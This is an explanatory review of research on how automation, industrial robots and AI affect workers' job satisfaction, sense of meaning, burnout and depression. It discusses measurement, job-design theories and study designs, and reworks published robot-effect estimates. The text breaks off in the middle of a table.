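# Automation, deskilling and the wellbeing of workers: the evidence on job satisfaction, meaning and burnout

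## What do job satisfaction, meaning, burnout and deskilling refer to, and how are they measured?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Most economic research on it concerns employment and wages. A smaller literature in psychology, economics and philosophy covers whether people who stay in work like their jobs, find them worth doing and stay healthy. Rohenkohl and Clarke (2023), in *What do we know about automation at work and workers' wellbeing?*, trace this question back through studies of factory automation in the 1950s, 60s and 70s. A 1984 review of research on workplace computers and job satisfaction reported "a mass of contradictory findings" and divided opinion on whether computers made jobs less skilled or more skilled.

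Some of that contradiction comes from grouping together different effects of automation and different measures of wellbeing. A new machine can change a worker's tasks, weaken a skill, add work, or make the worker fear losing the job, and each of these may affect wellbeing differently. "Wellbeing" also covers several outcomes, and researchers measure each with its own questions.

### Satisfaction and meaning

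Job satisfaction is a worker's overall rating of the job, including pay and conditions. Surveys usually measure it with a single question. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) use a national survey in which Finnish employees answered "How satisfied are you with your current job?" on a five-point scale from very unsatisfied to very satisfied. Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, point out that single questions on job satisfaction are typically as reliable as longer scales, and that the answers predict who will quit. Adaptation is a more serious problem than the use of a single question. People get used to bad jobs, expect less and call themselves satisfied, so if scores stay the same after a machine is introduced, the job may be as good as it was, or workers may have stopped hoping for better.

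Work meaningfulness is how far a worker finds the work significant and worth doing. Nikolova and Cnossen measure it with two statements from the European Working Conditions Survey, one about the feeling of doing useful work and one about the feeling of work well done. They combine the answers of 48,420 employees in 30 countries into an index from 0 to 100. The median worker scores about 90, and only about 5% disagree with either statement. Because most workers already score near the top, the index can register much larger falls in meaningfulness than rises.

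Satisfaction and meaning overlap only partly. In the European data, the correlation between meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions is 0.33, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the two share about a tenth of their variation. A nurse on an understaffed ward who believes in the work, resents the hours and goes home exhausted every night would score high on meaning and exhaustion but low on satisfaction. A well-paid clerk with pleasant colleagues may be satisfied but think the work pointless because nobody reads the reports. Software that took over the nurse's paperwork might relieve the exhaustion without changing how meaningful the work feels, while software that took over the conversations with patients could make the work less meaningful and the nurse no less exhausted. A study that measured only satisfaction could miss both changes.

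Nikolova and Cnossen found little evidence that skilled jobs are more meaningful. With other characteristics of the worker and the job held equal, plant and machine operators report more meaning than managers do, and university graduates report less than people with only primary schooling.

Philosophers have a more demanding idea of meaningful work than the surveys. *Significant Work Is About Self-Realization and Broader Purpose*, a review of definitions, includes Richard Arneson's, on which the work must be interesting, call for intelligence and initiative, and give the worker both considerable freedom over how to do it and a democratic say in how the firm runs it. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, boil the literature down to five aspects:

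- pursuing a purpose
- social relationships
- exercising skills and developing oneself
- self-esteem and recognition
- autonomy, meaning control over how, when and in what order to do the work

They conclude that robots can damage or improve each of these. In a later paper, *Employers have a Duty of Beneficence to Design for Meaningful Work*, Smids, Berkers and colleagues (2023) argue that such a list has an objective side, in that an outsider can judge how much room a job leaves for skill or autonomy, whatever the worker feels. Andrea Veltman goes further, arguing that meaningful work must feel good to the worker and also contribute something valuable to the world, and that this value can exist even when the worker fails to see it. Raising a child, for example, is still worthwhile when the parent finds it tedious. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* adopts Veltman's account.

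Surveys measure only the subjective half of this. That seems the right half for a study of how workers feel, but a worker whose job loses most of what is on the philosophers' list can adapt and keep giving the same answers.

### Engagement, burnout and mental disorder

Work engagement is energy, enthusiasm and absorption in the work, and disengagement is their absence. The Finnish survey measures engagement on a three-item scale. Employees rate how true it is that they are enthusiastic about their work, feel happy when deep in it, and feel "strong and vigorous" on the job. Bryson and colleagues distinguish engagement from satisfaction by its level of activation, since a satisfied worker may simply be content without putting energy into the work.

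The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three parts are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. WHO lists burnout in its International Classification of Diseases as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. It applies the term only to work, so exhaustion from caring for a sick parent does not count.

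The standard measure of burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and colleagues developed from interviews with people in caring professions. The version for general use has 16 items. *Work addiction, work engagement, job burnout, and perceived stress* gives a sample item from each part: "I feel burned out from my work" for exhaustion, "I have become less enthusiastic about my work" for cynicism, and a statement of confidence in getting things done, which is scored in reverse. Respondents say how often each statement applies to them, from never to every day.

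The inventory yields three scores, and *ME-Work*, a paper on measuring meaning at work, advises against adding them into one. A single total would hide differences that Leiter and Maslach (2016) report in *Latent burnout profiles*. They sorted the respondents in two large datasets by their pattern of scores and found five groups: high on all three parts (burnout), low on all three (engagement), and high on only exhaustion, only cynicism or only ineffectiveness. The cynical group matters most for deskilling, because someone whose job has become dull and simple may well become detached without being tired. A study that measures only exhaustion, as several rival scales do, would not detect this.

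Percentages of "burned-out" workers should be read with even more care, because researchers disagree on the cut-off. *Prevalence and correlates of depression, anxiety, and burnout among physicians*, a review of recent studies of doctors, found that some researchers count a doctor as burned out on one bad score out of three while others require all three, so the same answers would give very different rates.

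Some researchers define engagement as the opposite of burnout. Others, as Maslach and Leiter (2016) explain in *Understanding the burnout experience*, treat it as a separate state that tends to be low when burnout is high. On the second view, a tool could raise enthusiasm and exhaustion at the same time.

Common mental disorder is the usual umbrella term for depression and anxiety disorders. Unlike burnout, these are medical conditions and can have any cause. Population studies rarely have a clinician's diagnosis, so they use screening questionnaires. The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) asks how often in the past two weeks the respondent has had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep or little pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 is a common threshold for probable depression. The General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12) has twelve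 items on strain, sleep, concentration and confidence. It asks people to compare themselves with their usual state, so it detects recent changes better than long-standing distress. Rohenkohl and Clarke note that other studies just ask people to rate their own mental health or count their recent bad days. Researchers still disagree about how distinct burnout is from depression, and the questionnaires for the two pick up some of the same complaints.

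### Two meanings of deskilling

"Deskilling" can describe a job or a person. A job is deskilled when it comes to require less skill or judgement. Smids and colleagues give the example of warehouse order pickers who wear a headset. Software tells them where to walk and what to pick, item by item, and has them confirm each pick. The pickers have less chance to use their judgement, develop skills or act on their own initiative, and according to theories of job design, this is likely to hurt them. The same system can improve the job of the team leader, who gets help with decisions and more opportunity to coach.

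Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do unaided, after relying on a machine. For example, a delivery driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years might no longer be able to cross the city without it.

A job can lose skill without the worker losing it, and the reverse can also happen. An experienced picker may still know the warehouse by heart when a headset starts directing the work, so only the job has lost skill. A doctor who relies on software to read scans may slowly get worse at reading them alone, even though the job's formal demands haven't changed. The picker is likely to notice the change at once, but the doctor may not notice until the software fails, and a loss that nobody has noticed seems unlikely to make anyone unhappy.

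### Exposure, adoption and use

Studies also differ in what they mean by a worker "affected by" a technology. Some measure exposure, an estimate of how much the technology could affect an occupation, industry or region, whether or not a given worker uses it. Others measure adoption, meaning that the firm has introduced the technology, or use, meaning that the worker personally works with it.

The gaps between these are large. Bryson and colleagues cite an estimate that around 80% of employees are in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech on request. When the Finnish survey asked employees in 2023 about AI of any kind, 71% said their workplace did not use it, 19% said it did but they did not work with it themselves, and 9% said they worked with it. Fewer than 2% said it was "totally true" that AI was essential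 to their work. Use has spread since, but a study that gives every accountant the same exposure score still mostly describes accountants as a group, including those who have never used AI. Rohenkohl and Clarke make a similar point about older scores for "automation risk", which measure what is technically feasible, not what firms have done or would find worth paying for.

An advantage of exposure scores is that they are less influenced by workers' personal enthusiasm, because workers do not choose their scores in the way they choose to use a tool.

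### Reading an effect, and the designs behind it

Surveys use different scales, such as a five-point scale or an index out of 100, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD) so that they can be compared. One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

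In an experiment reported in *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), Dutch adults read about a factory worker and rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfied that worker would be. Ratings were 0.15 standard deviations (SD) lower when AI monitored safety than when human supervisors did. One SD of the ratings at the start of the experiment was about 1.1 points, so the effect is about a sixth of a point. This is small, and would put the average rating in the AI group at roughly the 44th percentile of the other group instead of the 50th. But a small average effect can hide a large harm to a few workers. The average would also fall by 0.15 SD if nine workers in ten felt no change and the tenth's satisfaction fell by 1.5 SD.

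Whether the technology caused a difference depends on the comparison. Four designs come up again and again in this field.

**Fixed effects** models compare each worker with the same worker in other years (or each firm or region with itself). This removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a gloomy temperament, but not of anything that changed along with the technology, such as a new manager. Tracking individual workers requires repeated interviews with the same people. The European survey draws a new sample each time, so Nikolova and Cnossen could follow only groups of similar workers, and they present their results as correlations.

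**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.5 in a warehouse that installs robots, and from 7.2 to 7.0 in a similar warehouse that doesn't. The estimated effect of the robots is the extra fall of 0.3 points. This estimate is right only if satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both warehouses without the robots.

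**An instrumental variable** is something that pushes firms to adopt a technology but affects workers' wellbeing only through that adoption. Researchers use only the part of adoption that this outside push explains, which approximates assigning the technology at random. Studies of industrial robots often use the number of robots that the same industry installed in other countries, on the reasoning that foreign purchases reflect better and cheaper robots rather than conditions in the local plant. This reasoning fails if a slump in world demand hits the industry everywhere, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

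In a **randomised trial**, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Trials give the clearest evidence about cause, but usually for one setting and a short period. Some randomised studies also use hypothetical situations. Nikolova's respondents judged an imaginary worker's job, so the result concerns what people expect of AI monitoring, and people can be wrong about what they would get used to.

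### Weak points in the data

Nearly all of these outcomes are self-reported. Maslach and Leiter call this a critical constraint on burnout research, much of which also surveys people only once. When someone rates their workload and exhaustion at the same time, a bad mood can worsen both ratings and make the two look more closely linked than they are. The survey method can also affect answers. Finland ran its survey face to face until 2018 and online in 2023, and people may admit different things to an interviewer than they would on an online form.

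Surveys taken after a workplace adopts a technology also typically miss the workers who lost their jobs or quit, as Rohenkohl and Clarke observe. According to Maslach and Leiter, cynicism is the part of burnout that best predicts leaving, so the workers who took the change worst are probably the most likely to be missing. This tends to make the technology's effects on workers look better than they were.

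Workers also choose their jobs, and often their tools. People who care about meaning look for meaningful work. Bryson and colleagues add that workers with stronger records of pay and employment are more likely to get the better jobs, so they check their results against each person's work history back to 2010. But they accept that these controls cannot remove every difference between people who use AI and those who don't. Keen employees may take up a new tool because they are already keen, and the tool's users will then look more engaged in a later survey.

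## Why would a change in tasks or autonomy affect wellbeing, and does it?

Automation usually takes over only some of a job's tasks. The worker keeps the rest, along with any new work the machine creates, such as checking its output. The effect on wellbeing should therefore depend on which tasks remain, and a score for an occupation's exposure to automation doesn't measure that. An accountant has more time to advise clients if software does the data entry, but may spend the day entering data if the software drafts the advice instead.

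Researchers have mostly used five theories to think about changes in tasks or autonomy. Braverman's deskilling thesis is about why firms simplify work, and the other four are about what people need from a job.

### Braverman's deskilling thesis

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that capitalist firms tend to use machinery to take the skill out of work. Skilled workers are expensive, and they are hard to supervise because they know better than the manager how to do the job and how long it should take. Managers therefore take over the planning and judgement and leave workers with simple steps to carry out. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution and expected it to spread from factories to offices.

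He drew heavily on "scientific management", which the engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in the early 1900s. In Taylor's method, as the psychologist Sharon Parker summarises it in *Does the Evidence and Theory Support the Good Work Design Principles?*, managers analyse a task, break it into simple elements, train workers to carry these out and watch them closely.

Parker also describes how work changed when conveyor belts and cutting machines reached British coal mines. Until then, groups of two to eight miners had chosen their own members, worked a short stretch of coal and done the whole job themselves. Under the new "longwall" method, forty to fifty men worked a long seam in three shifts, and each man repeated one task, such as boring holes for the next shift. Absenteeism, mistrust and conflict became common, and productivity was lower than under the old method despite the new machines.

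The mines also provided one of the best replies to Braverman. Eric Trist had studied the longwall method, and he and his colleagues later found pits where self-managing teams ran the same machinery with less absence and higher output. Managers using the same machines could therefore choose how to divide the work. The economist Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that many managers choose to leave workers some discretion, because people who only follow instructions cope badly with surprises. Other critics thought Braverman had romanticised the past by comparing modern workers with craftsmen, who were a minority even in 1900.

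Later data also count against deskilling as a general trend. The meta-analysis *Placing job characteristics in context* pooled studies of how workers have rated their jobs since 1975 and found that they reported more skill variety and autonomy over time. Wood (2011), in a thesis on the same question, also found that workers increasingly saw their tasks as significant and complete, though feedback had not improved. But an average can hide deskilling in particular jobs. If a firm hires analysts and cuts most of its typists, average skill rises even if the remaining typists' work gets narrower.

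Braverman deliberately left workers' feelings out of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. To predict whether a worker in a deskilled job becomes unhappy, researchers need a theory of what people want from work.

### What people need from a job

Robert Karasek's **demand-control model** (1979) describes jobs by two features. Demands are things like heavy workloads, time pressure and conflicting instructions. Control covers both the freedom to make decisions and the chance to use and learn skills. Crossing high and low levels of each gives four kinds of job:

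- high-strain, with high demands and low control (a call-centre agent with a script and a long queue)
- active, with high demands and high control (a surgeon)
- passive, with low demands and low control (a guard watching screens at night)
- low-strain, with low demands and high control (a repairer who sets the schedule)

Karasek expected high-strain jobs to do the most harm, and many researchers took his model to mean that control protects people from the effects of high demands. Control in the model includes skill, so deskilling reduces it by leaving the worker with fewer decisions to make and less to learn. The job then becomes high-strain if the employer uses the time saved to assign more cases, or passive if the worker just watches the software.

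The **job demands-resources model**, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues proposed in 2001, allows for many more features of a job. A demand is anything that takes sustained effort, and a resource is anything that helps people do the work or develop, including autonomy, feedback and support from colleagues. In the model, high demands mainly cause exhaustion, and missing resources mainly cause disengagement. Demerouti and colleagues found this pattern among 374 workers in human services, industry and transport, and it held when outside observers rated the working conditions. The model would explain why some workers in Leiter and Maslach's data were cynical but not exhausted. But researchers can classify almost anything as a demand or a resource, and an AI tool that drafts letters but needs constant checking would be both. This weakness makes the model easy to fit to results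 they already have.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's **self-determination theory** holds that people have three innate needs, which Nikolova and Cnossen describe as autonomy, competence (feeling able to meet challenges and make a difference) and relatedness (caring about bosses and colleagues and feeling that they care in return). When work meets none of these needs, people don't want to do it at any wage. When it meets them partly, people will work for the money. When it meets them fully, they work because the purpose of the tasks matches their own values, and the tasks feel meaningful. This suggests a threshold, so the same loss of autonomy might matter little to someone well above it and a great deal to someone close to it. The theory also implies that losing contact with colleagues can harm workers even if their skills don't suffer. For example, a junior lawyer who puts every question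 to a chatbot may learn as much as before but hardly ever talk to a senior colleague.

Parker (2014), in *Beyond Motivation*, a review of research on work design, describes the **job characteristics model** of Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham (1976) as the dominant account of motivation in this field. It has five features:

- variety: how many different activities and skills the job involves
- identity: whether the worker completes a whole piece of work from beginning to end
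- significance: how much the work affects other people
- autonomy: how much discretion the worker has over daily decisions
- feedback: how clearly the worker can see how well the job is going

Variety, identity and significance make the work feel meaningful, autonomy makes workers feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know the results. Hackman and Oldham expected these three experiences to increase motivation, satisfaction and performance, and to make workers less likely to quit.

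### An invented example: the claims handler

Hackman and Oldham combined the five features into one score:

Motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each feature gets a score from 1 to 7, so the overall score can range from 1 to 343. Suppose an insurance claims handler reads claims, decides what to pay, writes to customers and keeps the files. The employer could buy software that makes the decisions or software that does the paperwork.

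| The handler's job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Motivating potential | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 24 |
| Software makes the judgements | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Software does the paperwork | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 136 | 27 |

If the software makes the judgements, the handler collects documents and passes on decisions. Variety, identity and autonomy all fall. Feedback improves slightly because the system flags mistakes at once, and the work matters as much to customers as before, but the score still drops from 100 to 60. If the software does the paperwork instead, the handler can follow more claims from start to finish and spend longer on difficult ones, and the score rises to 136.

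In the formula, one more point of autonomy adds 20 points to this handler's motivating potential, while one more point of variety adds less than 7. The evidence doesn't support this difference in weight. In a 1987 meta-analysis, Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris found that adding the five scores predicts workers' reactions about as well as multiplying them.

The sum puts the handler's three jobs in the same order, but the two methods can rank other jobs very differently. A job that scores 7 on everything except autonomy, where it scores 1, has a motivating potential of 49, lower than any version of the handler's job, but a sum of 29, higher than all of them. If adding works as well as multiplying, low autonomy doesn't cancel out everything else, and an employer who reduces autonomy could partly compensate with more variety or better feedback. It would also be a mistake to take the handler's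 40% drop in motivating potential literally, since the sum falls by only 17%.

### Do people in better-designed jobs feel better?

On average, the features of a job are strongly associated with how satisfied people are with it. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) pooled 259 studies of 219,625 people. Motivational features, which include Hackman and Oldham's five, explained 34% of the variation in job satisfaction. Social features, such as support from colleagues, explained another 17%, and the physical and other conditions of the work another 4%. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR quotes the researchers as naming autonomy and social support as the two best predictors of satisfaction.

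Parker adds that the same meta-analysis linked job features to burnout, and that a sense of meaning was the main psychological link between these features and the outcomes. That fits the job characteristics model well. Support has been less consistent for the idea that people with a strong need for growth benefit most from enriched jobs.

Most of these studies surveyed people once and had the same person rate both the job and their satisfaction with it, so 34% is probably too high an estimate of what job design causes. Parker thinks workers' descriptions of their jobs are valid in most situations and points to longitudinal and quasi-experimental studies in which enriching jobs improved attitudes.

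Using their European survey data, Nikolova and Cnossen report that autonomy, competence and relatedness together explain about 60% of the variation in how meaningful people find their work. Their measure of autonomy includes choosing one's methods, speed and breaks, and applying one's own ideas. Competence covers skills, problem-solving and learning, and relatedness covers help and support from colleagues and the boss.

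That number is a share of the variation that the statistical model explains, and the model explains only 20.5% of the total. Autonomy, competence and relatedness therefore account for about 12% of all the variation between workers. The result is still useful for comparing factors. Income and benefits together made up less than half a percent of the explained variation, and relatedness contributed more than either autonomy or competence.

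The effects on the 100-point meaningfulness index also look modest. Ten more points of autonomy go with about 1.3 more points of meaningfulness, ten more of relatedness with 1.7, and ten more of competence with 0.4. If new software reduced a worker's autonomy from 70 to 40, these results would predict a drop of about 4 points in meaningfulness.

These are only correlations. People who care about meaning may choose freer jobs, and people who find their work meaningful may work harder and so earn more freedom. Either would make the effect of autonomy look larger than it is. Following groups of similar workers across survey years gave similar numbers, but this can't rule out either explanation. The survey also measured autonomy crudely, with a few questions, which tends to make its effect look smaller. So the true effect of losing autonomy could be smaller or larger than 4 points. The survey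 is better evidence that meaning doesn't mostly come from pay, because income and meaningfulness were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04).

### Job strain and clinical depression

A diagnosis of depression is a stricter test than a satisfaction score because it doesn't rest on the worker's own rating alone. In *Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression*, Madsen, Nyberg and colleagues (2017) studied job strain, Karasek's combination of high demands and low control. They pooled cohort studies, which record people's working conditions and then track who becomes ill.

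In six published studies, with 27,461 people and 914 cases of depression, workers with job strain were 1.77 times as likely as others to become depressed (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.13). Madsen and colleagues then obtained unpublished data on about 120,000 people from 14 cohorts, nearly all Nordic, and published their analysis plan before they began. In these data, workers with job strain were only 1.27 times as likely as others to become depressed (1.04 to 1.55).

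One likely reason for the gap is publication bias, since studies that find a link are easier to publish. The same research consortium had found a similar gap for coronary heart disease, where job strain raised the risk by 43% in cohorts that had already published the result and by 16% in those that had not. The case definitions for depression also differed. The published studies used diagnostic interviews, which pick up mild and untreated depression, while the unpublished data covered only people treated by a hospital. If job strain mostly causes milder depression, the unpublished estimate of 1.27 is too low for depression in general. It is probably still the safer estimate, because the researchers could not adjust their methods after seeing the results.

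The absolute difference is small. Over an average of 14 years, about 9.8 in every 1,000 workers with job strain were treated in hospital for depression, compared with 7.8 in every 1,000 workers without job strain.

It is hard to say how much of this the job causes. When Madsen and colleagues adjusted for people's depressive symptoms at the start, the extra risk almost vanished (1.03, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.32). People who were already low may have described their jobs more harshly, or the strain may already have caused those symptoms, in which case the adjustment removed part of a real effect. There is evidence for influence in both directions. Among people without depressive symptoms, those with job strain were 39% more likely to develop them later (16% after adjustment for small differences at the start). Among people without job strain, those with depressive symptoms were 46% more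 likely to report it later. Madsen and colleagues think the overall association may overstate the causal effect but is unlikely to come entirely from other factors.

The separate results for demands and control are the most relevant to deskilling. Low control predicted depression, but high demands did not. Low control was associated with about the same proportional increase in risk whether demands were high or low, which resembles the finding that adding job characteristics works as well as multiplying them. Workers in passive jobs, with little to do and little say, also had a higher risk than those in low-strain jobs. Madsen and colleagues urge caution about this last result because it came from exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a worker who only watches an automated system could be at risk even though the work is easy.

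### What happens when an employer changes the job?

Studies that follow workers through a change in their jobs are better evidence of cause, but they are rarer. Sharon Parker's 2003 study of lean production is one of the closest to deskilling. Lean production aims to run a factory with as little waste as possible, often by standardising how people work. Parker followed 368 employees of a British manufacturer for three years while the company introduced lean teams, assembly lines and more standardised procedures in different parts of the business, and compared them with employees whose work did not change in these ways.

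All the lean groups fared worse, and the assembly-line workers did worst. They became less committed to the company and less confident about taking on broader responsibilities, and they reported more job-related depression (a questionnaire measure of low mood about work, not a diagnosis). Falling autonomy, less use of skills and less say in decisions explained at least part of the harm. The company did not assign the systems at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but this is still a fairly direct observation of workers losing discretion and then feeling worse.

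In a 2016 study of 867 information technology workers at a large American company, Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues randomly assigned some work groups to a programme that gave staff more control over when and where they worked and trained supervisors to support their lives outside work. During the study, the company announced a merger. Among workers who had joined the study before the announcement, the programme raised job satisfaction and reduced burnout, stress and psychological distress over the next 12 months. It had few effects on those who joined later.

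This is strong evidence that changing working conditions can alter burnout in at least some circumstances, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from control and how much from kinder supervisors. The programme also changed people's control over their time, while software that takes over judgements would reduce their control over the work itself. The results around the merger suggest that extra autonomy may do little for people who are worried about the future of their jobs, although people were not randomly assigned to join before or after the announcement.

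Other experiments have changed how significant a task seems. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) describe field experiments in which fundraising callers performed better after the researchers connected them to the people who benefited from their work, while the performance of callers in comparison groups did not change significantly. In laboratory studies by Dan Ariely and colleagues, which Nikolova and Cnossen summarise, people searched pages for repeated letters or built Lego models. They did more work, and for less money, when the experimenters acknowledged the finished product than when they destroyed it. These experiments show that meaning affects effort, but they didn't measure whether participants were happier.

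### Are the tasks most exposed to AI the ones workers value?

If discretion and interest matter, so does whether AI is more likely to take over the good parts of jobs or the bad ones. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, by saying how far they agreed with 33 statements, such as that a task makes them feel happy or that they are free to decide how to do it. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks on the same statements. They measured exposure to AI with an index based on AI patents, and compared more and less exposed tasks among those that people mainly do on a computer.

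Tasks more exposed to AI, such as designing a page layout, scored higher than less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student, for needing new ideas (by 0.29 on a five-point scale), happiness (0.13) and freedom (0.11). They scored lower for in-person contact (by 0.23) and having to respond to other people's emotions (0.21). This pattern conflicts with the common expectation that AI will mostly take routine work and leave people with the interesting parts.

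There are reasons to doubt the strongest result. The difference in creativity did not appear when Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings. They think the human raters underestimated how much novelty their tasks involved, but people who do a task are probably better judges of it than a language model. They also defend the model's ratings by showing that adding them to the human ones improved a standard measure of agreement by 0.108. But adding the same ratings in shuffled order improved it by 0.079, so most of the gain did not depend on matching the model's ratings to the right tasks.

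The differences in happiness and freedom did appear in the human ratings, but they are small. Only 7 of the 33 statements showed a gap of at least 0.1 points in the main analysis, and "feels pointless" and "feels meaningful and worthwhile" were not among them. The exposed tasks seem slightly more pleasant than the others and seem to offer slightly more freedom, with no clear difference in how worthwhile people find them.

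Exposure also covers tasks that AI could do and tasks that it could only speed up. A designer might use AI to try out more ideas, or might spend the day tidying up layouts that the software produced. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide how AI is used, and workers seldom do. Few researchers have studied this decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred technology at work and found that 14 dealt with who has the authority to decide, and only 4 with how firms divide tasks between people and AI.

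## Did industrial robots make work less meaningful or harm mental health?

Factories have used industrial robots for decades, so researchers have much more data on them than on AI. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body whose counts most of this research relies on, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that can do several kinds of task and moves along at least three axes. This includes welding arms in car plants but not conveyor belts. According to WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024), the world had about 400,000 industrial robots in 1990 and three million in 2020.

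A robot can improve some jobs in a workplace and make others worse. Barrett and colleagues (2012) studied a hospital pharmacy that installed a drug-dispensing robot. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. The assistants had taken pride in knowing where every medicine belonged, but now they mostly loaded the machine. The technicians gained status because the robot often stalled and only they had permission to fix it, even when the assistants knew how. A survey that averaged the three groups' answers might have found no change.

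### Robots and meaning in 20 European countries

*Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) estimates the average effect of robots across 14 industries in 20 countries. It uses about 26,000 workers' answers to the European Working Conditions Survey in 2010, 2015 and 2021, and matches each worker to the growth of robots in their industry and country between 2005 and 2020. The survey doesn't record whether individual workers have been near a robot.

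They measured meaningfulness with the two statements Nikolova and Cnossen had used, about useful work and work well done. They also measured autonomy, competence and relatedness, though autonomy here covers only control over the order, method and speed of tasks. They scaled each index to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

For a worker surveyed in 2015, the robot measure starts with the number of robots per 10,000 workers that the industry added between 2010 and 2014. The number of workers is always the number in 2000, so an industry that lays people off doesn't appear to have gained robots. A few industries added far more robots than the rest, so the researchers compressed the scale with a function called the inverse hyperbolic sine:

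robotization = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), where x is the number of robots added per 10,000 workers

This behaves almost exactly like a logarithm, except when x is close to zero. Unlike a logarithm, it also works when an industry added no robots or lost some.

Their instrument was the growth in robot use in the same industry in the other countries. This guards against reverse causation, such as a Dutch food company buying robots because its staff are unhappy and keep leaving.

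Nikolova and colleagues use this instrument to estimate that doubling robotization lowers meaningfulness by 0.9%, autonomy by 1%, competence by 0.7% and relatedness by 0.3%. The last two results are weaker. When they controlled for how easily each industry could move its work abroad, the effect on relatedness was no longer statistically significant and the effect on competence was only marginally significant. The 2021 survey also did not include the competence questions.

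### How large is the loss of meaning?

Robots per worker grew by an average of 389% across the 14 industries between 2005 and 2020. From this, Nikolova and colleagues calculate that work became about 3.5% less meaningful for a typical worker. Their summary for the Brookings think tank, *Robots make your work less meaningful*, gives the figure as 3.4%. Both figures are too high because the calculation doesn't fit the model that produced the estimate.

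The model's coefficient for meaningfulness is −0.447 points. Dividing by the average score of 50 gives 0.009, which means that a 1% increase in robots goes with a fall of about 0.009%. The researchers then multiply: 0.009 × 389 = 3.5%. That would be correct if the effect followed a straight line, with each extra robot doing the same harm as the one before. But in a logarithmic model the harm from each extra robot shrinks as robots accumulate, so the calculation has to use the logarithm of the growth:

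- A rise of 389% multiplies the number of robots by 4.89.
- The natural logarithm of 4.89 is 1.59.
- 0.447 × 1.59 = 0.71 points, which is 1.4% of 50.

The table applies both methods to several increases.

| Increase in robots | Straight-line method | Logarithmic method | Logarithmic method, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| 178% (the median industry, 2005–2020) | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
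| 389% (the average industry, 2005–2020) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.07 |
| 750% (from food production to car making) | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.10 |

The gap between the straight-line and logarithmic estimates widens as the increase in robots gets larger. Robots in mining rose by about 2,600%, and the straight-line method would predict that miners lost 23% of their sense of meaning, which is more than one standard deviation. The logarithmic method gives about 3%. Mining also inflates the 389% figure, which is a simple average of 14 industries' growth rates. Mining had almost no robots in 2005 (0.4 per 10,000 workers) and only 11 per 10,000 in 2020. Without mining, the average is about 219%.

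Even the corrected figures are approximate, because the model uses the number of robots an industry added over four years, while the growth rates are for its total number of robots. "Doubling robotization" therefore strictly means adding robots twice as fast. The difference hardly matters for food and cars. Between 2016 and 2020, food producers added about 20 robots per 10,000 workers and car makers added about 171, and the model also gives a loss of 1.9% with those numbers.

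The SD column is the most informative, because the percentages depend on the average of 50, which the researchers chose. If they had set it at 100 and kept the SD at 10, every percentage would be half as large. A loss of 0.07 SD over 15 years would be hard to notice in any one worker.

### Is it the robots or the industries?

A more serious doubt is whether robots caused even this small loss. The model includes fixed effects for countries and years but not for industries, so it compares car making with other industries, including education and research, as well as with car making in other years. In 2020, car makers had 629 robots per 10,000 workers, and education and research had 3. In 2021, workers' average meaningfulness score was 48 in car making and 51 in education and research. Long before car makers used robots, teachers probably found their work more meaningful than assembly workers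 did.

The instrument can't solve this problem, because car plants in other countries have assembly lines too. Controls for occupation, education and working hours remove part of the difference, but the occupational groups are very broad. Nikolova and colleagues describe the changes in their outcomes over time as modest.

Workers also choose their industries. In the working paper, *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) wrote that their instrument could not correct for this. In the later published article, they write that the same instrument can. The working paper seems right, because people who care little about meaning may be drawn to factory work in every country.

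The estimate does hold up when the researchers drop any one country, and even when they allow each country to change in its own way from survey to survey. In the working paper, accounting for offshoring reduced the effects on meaningfulness and autonomy by about a third, but both remained. The finding is best read as a small negative association that may be causal, though any causal effect is probably smaller than the published percentages.

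### Which workers lost autonomy?

The differences between workers are larger than the average effects. The table converts the working paper's results into points per doubling of robotization, on indices with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Worker | Change in autonomy | Change in meaningfulness |
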